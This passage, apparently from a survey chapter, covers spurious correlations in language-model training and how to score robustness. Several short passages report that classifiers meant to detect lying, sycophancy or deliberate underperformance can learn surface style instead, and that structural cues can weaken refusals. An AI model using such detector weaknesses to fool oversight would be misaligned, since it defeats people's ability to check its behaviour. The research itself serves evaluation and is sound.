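All the tests so far start from a trained model and a suspected cue. An experimenter can instead plant the cue in the training data. She trains a model on data in which two chosen features always occur together, then tests it on examples in which they conflict. Because she built the data, she knows exactly how strong the correlation was, which is rarely possible for a model trained on a large part of the web. The test also shows which feature the model learns when both predict the label equally well. As in He's toy example, this depends on the model and the training method.

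### Two features that always occur together

An experiment from August 2026 ran this contest for hundreds of pairs of features. In one case, the training data consisted of Spanish code labeled X and English prose labeled Y.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

A classifier trained on Spanish code labeled X and English prose labeled Y can get every training example right by recognizing either Spanish or code. If it relies on language, it will label Spanish prose X and English code Y, and if it relies on whether the text is code, it will swap those labels. In the experiment, the classifier relied on language.

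The author used 37 features, each with two opposite values:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4 | Code, many figures, many negations |
| Style and voice | 11 | Language, hedging, first person, emotional tone |
| Structure | 6 | Questions, storytelling, arguing for a position |
| Content and behaviour | 7 | Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy, refusal |
| Inserted marks | 9 | A random string, a fixed opening sentence, all capitals |

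These make 666 possible pairs, of which 663 could fill all four cells of a grid. The author trained on each of those 663 pairs twice, once with the correlation in each direction (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose). That gave 1,326 contests.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and a script inserted the mechanical marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each feature separately. Both classes covered the same topics, and the author matched passage lengths in the test set but not in the training set.

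The author mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and compared two ways of turning it into a classifier. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until it answers X or Y correctly. Probing leaves the model unchanged and trains a linear classifier on its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads), averaged over the passage.

### Feature strength

For two features A and B, the margin D(A, B) is the classifier's log-odds in favour of the answer A suggests over the answer B suggests. It is averaged over the two test cells. The log-odds use natural logarithms and are measured in nats, so a margin of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1. If a classifier favoured language over code by 6 nats on Spanish prose and by 4 nats on English code, D(language, code) would be 5 nats.

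The author found that a single number for each feature, its *feature strength* s, predicts these margins fairly well:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If language beats code by 5 nats and code beats lying by 4, the rule predicts that language will beat lying by 9. The author fitted the strengths to all the measured margins by least squares. Only the differences between strengths matter, because adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predictions.

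To test the rule, the author left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs and predicted the missing margin. For fine-tuning, the predictions explained 74% of the variance in the margins and picked the right winner for 92.4% of pairs. For probing, the figures were 85% and 96.5%. But both features in a missing pair still appeared in dozens of other pairs. The test therefore shows that one number summarizes a feature's contests well, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict a feature's strength without running contests for it.

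The strongest features included language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of some letters), both of which are visible throughout a passage. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired emotional language with false claims and neutral language with true ones. The fine-tuned classifier then grouped a flatly worded passage with the neutral texts, at odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in it was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. A lie detector trained on data like this could end up detecting emotional language instead.

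Making the losing feature more extreme, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved fine-tuned classifiers towards it by 3.7 nats on average. This reversed 58% of near-ties but not the clear results. The same change moved probes by only 0.22 nats and reversed one contest in 663.

There is a simple explanation for the probe results. Suppose that writing in Spanish instead of English shifts the average activations by a vector **a**, that code instead of prose shifts them by **b**, and that the two shifts add up. The average for Spanish code then differs from the average for English prose by **a** + **b**, and a simple linear probe scores texts along that direction. Spanish prose lies (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint between the two training classes, so its score is

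(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2

A positive score means X, so the probe follows language if language shifts the activations further than code does. In this simplified model, a feature's strength is half the squared length of its shift. Shifts in real activations don't add exactly, but the measured shifts predicted the probe strengths well.

The average shift over the whole passage predicted fine-tuning strength less well than the shift at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The rank correlations were 0.63 and 0.85. A short string such as "xq7#Kp2v" hardly changes the average, yet fine-tuned models picked up such marks easily, perhaps because they can attend to one place in the text.

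The rankings were similar in other models. On 100 pairs, the probe ranking correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those of four models from three developers, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. Reward models trained on confounded preferences also followed the ranking.

Some results do not fit the rule of one number per feature. A fine-tuned model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed, although the same two features were competing. The author found no general explanation. When two features had similar strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every input, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. Probing and fine-tuning agreed less with six correlated features than with two,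 so the ranking from pairs does not carry over directly to larger sets.

The author also has doubts about the work's rigour, because AI systems carried out most of it from the author's designs and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The author worries most about how the passages were generated, having only spot-checked them. The good fit of the strengths does not remove this worry, because a consistent flaw in how the passages express a feature would also give that feature a consistent strength.

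### Steering a model towards the weaker feature

A developer who wants a model to use the weaker feature can name that feature in the prompt during training. One instruction was to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore every other property. Naming a feature usually made fine-tuned classifiers rely on it more, even when they had previously favoured the other feature. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, this worked even when the named feature was lying. Naming a feature had little effect on probes, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The instruction seems to have changed the model's answers without much changing how it represented the text.

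Another option is to add examples from a third cell of the grid. If code is the intended feature, the developer can add English code with the label X and keep only Spanish prose for testing. Across the 663 pairs, adding a third cell typically moved classifiers 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the classifiers handled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. The method generally failed when the gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats. Most of these failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours.

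The author also tried adding smaller numbers of counterexamples, and found that their number mattered more than their share of the data.

### Correlations in post-training data

Classification is a narrow test of what a language model learns, because most post-training teaches a model to write whole answers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted patterns in the data for three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked as good or bad.

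They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, in which the pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. This gave 162 models. Some patterns added an irrelevant feature, such as a date, to the right answers. Others restricted the training data, for instance to maths problems with answers from 1 to 5. The table gives average accuracy in percent for six of the datasets, first with 10% of examples affected and then with 90%.

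| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answer is late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: the right answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
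| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths, while SFT does better on questions about documents. The finding about SFT does not hold for the "no answer" data, where SFT fell from first place to last. On two further instruction tasks, SFT scored zero and KTO below 1%, so those tasks provide little evidence about robustness.

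The amount of training may explain part of the difference between methods. SFT went through the data three times with a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas DPO and KTO went through it once, with rates of 0.000003 and 0.000005. DPO and KTO may have changed the models less, which would limit both the harm from bad data and the gain from good data. Every training set contained the pattern, so the results don't show how much harm the 10% version did.

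Stable accuracy does not rule out reliance here either, because a model could learn to put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. To detect this, an evaluator would have to count unnecessary dates or ask the model to choose between a right answer without a date and a wrong one with a date.

Further training does not necessarily remove a shortcut that a model has learned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* started with models that had learned the link between "ambiance" and positive reviews, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. Overall, the models used the link about as much as before.

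### Subtler cues

Many early experiments planted a single word or punctuation mark. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) considered such cues unrealistically simple and built a benchmark with seven types of cue in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. Three depend on whether a text contains a particular word, one of several synonyms, or a name from a category such as countries. Two depend on style (formal or casual, Shakespeare or Hemingway). The last two use reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth that also discuss another aspect, such as its aroma. Either the choice of aspect or the reviewer's opinion of it correlates with the rating.

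The single-word cue was "honestly", added to restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. The chance of adding it was 0% for one-star reviews, 25% for two stars, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five, multiplied by a strength λ between 0 and 1. One test set kept the pattern at full strength, and an "anti-test" set reversed it, so that every one-star review contained the word and no five-star review did. A model that ignores the cue should score about the same on both.

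In a task with four emotions, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3% when Zhou and colleagues reversed the link with "honestly". Three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters generally did better, but none was robust to every cue. Their results in the emotion task are below, in macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives each emotion equal weight.

| Cue | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
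|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 76.1 → 44.2 | 67.5 → 56.5 | 71.4 → 48.5 |
| Country or city | 74.0 → 72.1 | 71.8 → 70.8 | 77.8 → 76.7 |
| Formal or casual style | 70.7 → 34.8 | 75.4 → 39.8 | 73.5 → 42.1 |

The larger Llama 2 model was less affected by "honestly" in this task, but on Yelp its score fell from 72.3 to 16.1, while the smaller model's fell only from 51.4 to 47.2. Methods designed to resist shortcuts were also inconsistent. One of them, A2R, first selects the sentences that seem relevant and then classifies the text. On Yelp, a separate sentence naming a country or city barely affected it, but its score fell from 48.9 to 12.7 when the cue was an author's style, which runs through every sentence.

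A language model rewrote the texts for the style tests, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed which label was correct for some middling reviews. This could explain some errors, but probably not drops of more than 30 points between two sets of rewritten texts.

### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

A model can also learn to associate a sentence structure with a subject area, or *domain*. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, describe structure as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

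To plant this kind of link, they took facts from Wikipedia and gave each domain its own sentence structure, with neutral wording like "X has an association with Y". They trained OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 examples and tested it on five versions of each prompt. In the table, "same domain" means the prompt has the structure used for that kind of fact in training, and "other domain" means it has a structure used for another kind of fact. The figures are percent accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter version.

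| Prompt | Same domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84 | 50 |

The drop in the first row shows the model relied on the prompt's form. Antonyms made no difference within a domain, so some of the meaning had little effect on its output. But random words with the right parts of speech reduced accuracy to 13%, so structure alone was not enough.

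The neutral wording also makes the result harder to interpret. "Is located in" signals that the answer is a place, but "has an association with" could introduce almost any fact. Apart from the name itself, the structure was the main clue to which kind of fact should follow. A model that treated the structure as part of the question learned something useful for that data, even though the habit would cause mistakes elsewhere.

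Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same problem in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered that example correctly with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B classified the sentiment of tweets with 85% accuracy in-domain and 48% cross-domain, and GPT-4o with 69% and 36%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both cases.

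This is weaker evidence than the planted experiment. A model that got an answer right with one wording will tend to do better on a close variant than a model that got it wrong, whatever the reason, so the sorting itself creates part of the gap. By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model that relies on structure should also score high in-domain with antonyms and random words, but OLMo 2 scored only 46% and 15%, which looks more like reliance on particular words. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They also report that links between structure and domain can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

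### Confident guesses about unfamiliar people

A planted correlation can also affect tools that check a model's answers. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including birth city, university and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the researchers drew it at random. They trained small models on half of the people, then asked the models about people who were not in the training data.

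Many detectors rely on a model being less certain when it makes something up. This works at ρ = 0, because nothing about an unfamiliar name suggests a city. At ρ = 0.9, a model can infer a likely city from the surname and state it as confidently as a fact it has learned. All the detectors Wang and colleagues tested got worse as ρ rose, including probes of the model's activations, and most performed poorly at 0.9. Training models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

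In this artificial world, a guess from the surname would usually be right for a new person drawn by the same rule, so some of the confidence has a statistical basis. The detectors therefore fail specifically at separating knowledge from inference. The confidence becomes dangerous when a particular person is an exception to the rule.

For GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, nobody outside the developers knows the correlations in the training data. Wang and colleagues instead measured the overlap between Wikipedia articles that mention the things in the question and those that mention the things in the answer. Models were more confident and answered more consistently when the overlap was greater. In the two open models on which they could run the full set of detectors, most detectors did little better than chance on the answers with the most overlap. This pattern fits the results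 from planted correlations, but overlap is a rough measure of spurious correlation because a correct answer will often share articles with its question too.

### Examples in a prompt and an agent's memory

A model can pick up a correlation without any change to its weights if its prompt contains labelled examples to imitate and a cue matches the label in all of them. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Tang and colleagues planted shortcut patterns in such examples to test whether language models would follow them. In the feature-strength experiment, a similar test used 32 pairs. The resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.63 with the one from fine-tuning, but the margins were roughly one-sixth as large. The experiment's 1.7-billion-parameter model could barely classify from examples, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly larger models would follow such a cue.

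AI agents that store records of past tasks and retrieve them later can carry a correlation from one task to another. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent whose records of heating food mention a microwave. The type of task determines both which records the agent retrieves and which action is right, so the word "microwave" in a retrieved record correlates with the action "go to microwave". The agent may then go to the microwave whenever the word appears, even if the current task doesn't require it. If it saves a record of that action, it adds another example of the correlation.

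The researchers found these correlations in agents' records rather than planting them. They searched records of household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping for pairs of variables that were statistically related although neither caused the other. They then tested four memory systems with three language models. Memory improved accuracy on ordinary tasks but also made agents more likely to act on spurious correlations when the memory contained them. After an agent retrieved a misleading record, its later decisions were often less accurate too.

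Part of the difference is unavoidable, because an agent without memory cannot retrieve a misleading record. The results also depend on the researchers' account of what causes what. In most of the tests, the most harmful type of link was one whose common cause, such as a user's unstated preference, was missing from the records, which makes that cause hard to confirm.

### How closely planted correlations resemble natural ones

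The main objection to all these experiments is that planted correlations are cleaner and stronger than natural ones. In the experiments that pitted Spanish against code, the training data contained no exceptions to the planted correlation. Natural datasets usually contain some, as MultiNLI does for the word-overlap rule.

Weaker planted correlations usually do less harm. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the correlation strength λ in their benchmark, the gap between the test and anti-test sets shrank in most cases. They also used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words of the input, to estimate how much "honestly" pushed BERT towards a five-star rating. The estimate fell from 1.58 at λ = 1 to 0.53 at λ = 0.8. Results at full strength may therefore greatly overstate how much a model would rely on the same cue in ordinary data.

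If the number of counterexamples matters more than their share, as the feature-strength experiment found, then comparing percentages isn't enough, because dataset size matters too. A 95% correlation leaves 50 exceptions in a thousand examples but 50,000 in a million, so a model might learn the intended feature from the larger set but not the smaller one. The exceptions also have to be informative. Many in MultiNLI are not, because a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

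In some real training sets, a spurious feature matches the label as perfectly as in the planted ones, especially when a developer generates the examples. For instance, a developer who wants to detect models that deliberately do badly on tests, but has no real cases, might use a special procedure to produce them and take the normal cases from ordinary use. Every positive example would then have the style of that procedure and no negative one would, so a classifier could learn the style instead of the behaviour. The low strength of lying and sycophancy suggests that this risk is serious, and a planted correlation models it closely.

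Planted correlations are a poorer model of web text, which contains many overlapping partial correlations. For web text, the experiments are better evidence of which cues a model picks up easily than of how often it relies on them, especially since using only six features already disrupted the pattern found with pairs.

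## Scoring robustness: averages, worst groups and single answers

Every experiment described so far produces at least two sets of answers, such as one before an edit and one after it. An evaluator has to reduce them to a number, and the same answers can look stable or erratic depending on how they are scored.

### Accuracy drop and worst-group accuracy

The simplest score is the accuracy drop, A₀ − A₁, where A₀ is a model's accuracy on the original inputs and A₁ is its accuracy on the altered ones. Some evaluators divide this by A₀ to get a relative drop. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a language model, reports a relative drop of 30–40% when the prompt contained documents that lacked the answer. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. A relative drop is hard to interpret without the baseline. Falls from 50% to 35% and from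 10% to 7% are both relative drops of 30%, but the first loses five times as many correct answers.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio A₁/A₀, capped at 1. An agent that does better when someone rewords its instructions therefore gets the same perfect score as one whose results stay the same, even though the improvement shows that the wording affected its results.

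Worst-group accuracy looks for failures within the average. If y is the label and a is the spurious feature, the formula is

worst-group accuracy = min over (y, a) of accuracy on group (y, a)

The evaluator has to measure worst-group accuracy on new examples. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes models that did well on every group in their training data and had high average test accuracy, but did badly on the worst group in the test data.

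The score also requires someone to name the feature and label each example with it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that such labels are often unavailable.

Small groups cause another difficulty. Suppose ten groups have 50 examples each, and a model's true accuracy is 80% in all of them. By chance alone, the best and worst observed accuracies will differ by about 17 points on average, and the worst will be about 71%. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this inflates most common measures of the gap between groups. For the variance, they give the size of the error exactly:

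expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

An evaluator can estimate the last term and subtract it. The interval around a score usually comes from the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many random samples drawn with replacement from the data. But this resampling adds its own noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that as well. On a real income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did after the correction.

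### Consistency and spread across variants

Evaluators can also apply the consistency score from contrast sets to questions with many altered versions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school maths problems, in many variations. One problem asks for Jessica's age, and the added sentence compares her age 20 years ago with that of Claire's father. They reported two scores:

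- Micro accuracy is the share of all altered problems that the model solves.
- Macro accuracy is the share of original problems for which the model solves every altered version.

Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95% of the original problems with chain-of-thought prompting. On a sample of 4,000 altered problems, its micro accuracy, the share of altered problems solved, was 72.4%. Its macro accuracy was only 6.0%, because that measure counts an original problem as solved only if the model solves all of its altered versions, and each problem had about 40. Macro accuracy therefore depends heavily on the number of versions and is comparable only between tests with the same number per problem.

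Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised micro accuracy to 77.8% and macro accuracy to 15%. Taking the most common of 20 sampled answers raised micro accuracy to 88.1% and macro accuracy to 30%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 samples had the right answer, so the irrelevant sentence usually made the right answer less likely, but Codex could still produce it.

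The spread between the best and worst variant, which Sclar and colleagues used for prompt layouts, shows how much an evaluator's choices could change a model's accuracy, but not whether the model misses the same questions each time. A model could score 70% with each of two prompts, a spread of zero, yet answer only 40% of the questions correctly both times. *SCORE* (2025), an evaluation framework, therefore reports a consistency rate alongside the range of accuracies. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), SCORE tests models with ten equivalent prompts, shuffled answer options, and five runs with different random seeds.

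Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency across repeated runs of the same task. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at task t, and there are T tasks, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five. The researchers ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on web research and customer-service tasks. All the models had low consistency, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the developer allowed it.

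Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs vary more. The formula could also explain this, because an agent that fails every time scores as perfectly consistent. Measuring only five runs also overstates consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, but would score 0 with unlimited runs.

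### Gains and losses that cancel out

Accuracy can stay level while a model's answers to many questions change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this by putting meaningless text in front of benchmark questions. Let sᵢ₀ be the model's probability of answering question i correctly with no added text, and sᵢⱼ the probability with added text j. For M added texts and N questions, they define

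Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = −(the average of Δᵢ over the 10% of questions where it is lowest)

On a test with 100 questions, the added text might lower the chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.4 on ten questions, raise it from 0.3 to 0.8 on another ten, and have no effect on the remaining 80. The accuracy drop is then 0 because the gains and losses cancel, but instability is 20 × 0.5/100 = 0.10 and worst-tail degradation is 0.5.

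Effects in opposite directions can still cancel, because Δᵢ is an average over the added texts. If five texts raise the chance of a right answer by 0.4 and five lower it by 0.4, the question counts as perfectly stable.

The researchers made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from random strings of three to eight letters, excluding any strings that resembled common English words. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four datasets: the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and the open-ended Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

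The table gives results for five of the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the last two columns are corrected for noise.

| | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
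| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four datasets, but its accuracy fell by an average of 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of GPQA questions. Mistral-Large-3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth. The random letters changed average accuracy more for some other models, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 8.5 points on GPQA and lowering DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

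One of the affected questions was 22 / 2 + 9. Without the added text, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then calculated the result and switched to 20. With the added text, it also began with 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. The prompt asked for an answer and a brief explanation, so the model tended to choose before it calculated. This may have made its answers easier to disturb.

Different models changed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. Noise cannot explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers randomly in half, the changes calculated from each half correlated at 0.60 to 0.87. Questions on which one model is unstable are therefore of little use for testing another.

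### Separating real changes from noise

Both of these scores would be positive even if the added text had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, and an evaluator collects 20 answers with the added text and 20 without it, the two observed accuracies will differ by about 13 points on average, purely by chance. These differences cancel out when averaged across questions, unless the evaluator takes absolute values first. Worst-tail degradation is even more sensitive to chance, because it selects the questions where accuracy happened to fall the most. If the model got every question in the test right half the time, worst-tail degradation would be about 28 points even if the added text had no effect.

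Zhang and colleagues estimate this *noise floor* with a bootstrap. For each question, they sample with replacement from the 20 answers the model gave without added text to make one imitation baseline and ten imitation context groups. Any difference between these groups must be noise, since all the answers come from the same condition. They calculate both scores on the imitation data, repeat the process 1,000 times, and subtract each score's average from its observed value.

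The correction can be large. Before it, GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation on GPQA was 28.9 points, of which the floor accounted for 16.8. Mistral-Large-3's was 65.3 points, of which the floor accounted for 12.1. The corrected values are still rough because the tail, a tenth of the GPQA questions, contains only 19. The 95% interval around Mistral's uncorrected score runs from 49.1 to 79.1.

As a check, the researchers used half of each model's answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, so that bad luck in the first half could not inflate the result. The loss was 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 61.7 for Mistral-Large-3. These and most other scores were slightly higher than with the bootstrap correction, so subtracting the floor seems to remove a little too much. This is probably because noise has less influence on which questions rank worst when some of them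 really have got worse.

Without a noise floor, ordinary variation can look like sensitivity. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports how often models changed their verdict on a picture when the labelled examples in the prompt changed. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict 11.4% of the time, but it also did so 9.1% of the time when nothing changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rates were 6.8% and 1.5%, so the choice of examples had a much clearer effect than it did for GPT-5.5.

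More samples per question reduce this noise, but they do not make up for having few questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. Data variance comes from which questions the test happens to include. Comparing results question by question reduces its effect, because questions that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the evaluator treats their scores as independent and takes one answer per problem. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required difference to 2–4 points. Robustness tests are well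 suited to pairing because each altered question already has an original.

A model can also look stable because its accuracy is low. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 and a worst-tail degradation of 5.4, but it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly without added text, so it had few right answers to lose. Even if the added text had made all of them wrong, the average loss on the worst tenth could not have exceeded 38 points (3.8 divided by 0.1). GPT-5.5's result on SimpleQA is better evidence of stability, since its instability was 2.4 with a baseline accuracy of 50.0%.

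### Context length and reasoning

Even 10 tokens of random letters made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 less stable on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept rising as the text grew to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A test with short distractions may therefore miss the questions that a model fails in a long document.

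For smaller open models, length can lower average accuracy too. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that adding 30,000 spaces lowered accuracy by at least 7% on every task, and by 48% for a Llama model on one task. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 lost less accuracy as the context grew.

Random letters are an artificial distraction, so Zhang and colleagues also tried web pages, random real words, and earlier questions with their answers. All three caused instability in GPT-5.4. The different types of text affected only partly overlapping sets of questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 between types on MMLU-Pro.

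Reasoning reduces worst-tail degradation but does not eliminate it. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered it from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall and requires little reasoning. Going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce it further for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

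Training that improves accuracy can make a model less stable. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B scored higher than the base version (78.5% vs. 58.5%), but its worst-tail degradation was also higher (40.7 vs. 24.5). For these open models, the researchers read the probability of the right option directly from the model, which avoids sampling noise.

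Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five small open models. In their running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1 nats, although the added sentence suggests no other city. They traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When these heads attended to the irrelevant sentence, they passed on less support from the question for the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. These distractions contained real words, so the same heads may not explain the effect of random letters on much larger models.

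### Choosing a score

The right score depends on how much harm a failure does and who bears it. The average drop in accuracy is a fair measure when a system answers many separate, low-stakes questions, because gains on some can make up for losses on others. It is a poor measure when the errors are concentrated in one kind of input, or when an agent can do lasting damage with a single wrong step.

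| Question | Suitable score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many more errors will there be overall? | Accuracy drop | Baseline accuracy |
| Does the model fail when a known cue misleads? | Worst-group accuracy | Size of each group |
| Will it work however a user words the request? | Consistency across variants | Number of variants |
| How far could the choice of prompt change a ranking? | Spread | Number of prompts |
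| How often do irrelevant changes alter its answers? | Instability or flip rate | Noise floor |
| How bad are the worst losses? | Worst-tail degradation | Noise floor and baseline accuracy |

Some evaluations need other measures, such as attack success rate when someone is trying to make the model fail, or effective robustness when the models being compared differ in ordinary accuracy.

Showing that a change is harmless takes more evidence than failing to find a difference. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. The share of questions that only one version answered correctly was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

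To show that two accuracies differ by less than a margin m, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 8.56 × d / m²

questions, where d is the share on which the two versions disagree about right and wrong. This gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence at the usual 5% error rate if the true difference is zero. Singh aims for the same 80% but uses a factor of 6.18, which gives a chance of only about 60%, because the test can fail in either direction and the smaller factor allows for only one. In one experiment, Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 points, but they disagreed on 17.66% of the problems, so confirming a margin of 2 points would take about 3,780 (or 2,730 with the smaller factor). The same calculation applies to original and altered prompts. It assumes that the evaluator grades the answers properly, which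 can matter more than any of these effects. In one test, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output, and its measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

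## Tests on shifted data where no feature is named

Most of the tests so far require someone to decide in advance what to change, such as a word, a prompt layout or a block of random letters. With a benchmark of shifted data, the evaluator instead trains a model on data from one source, tests it on data from other sources, and compares the scores. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. But texts from two sources differ in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy does not show which difference caused it. The new texts may be harder, or their annotators may have followed different rules.

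### How BOSS chose its datasets

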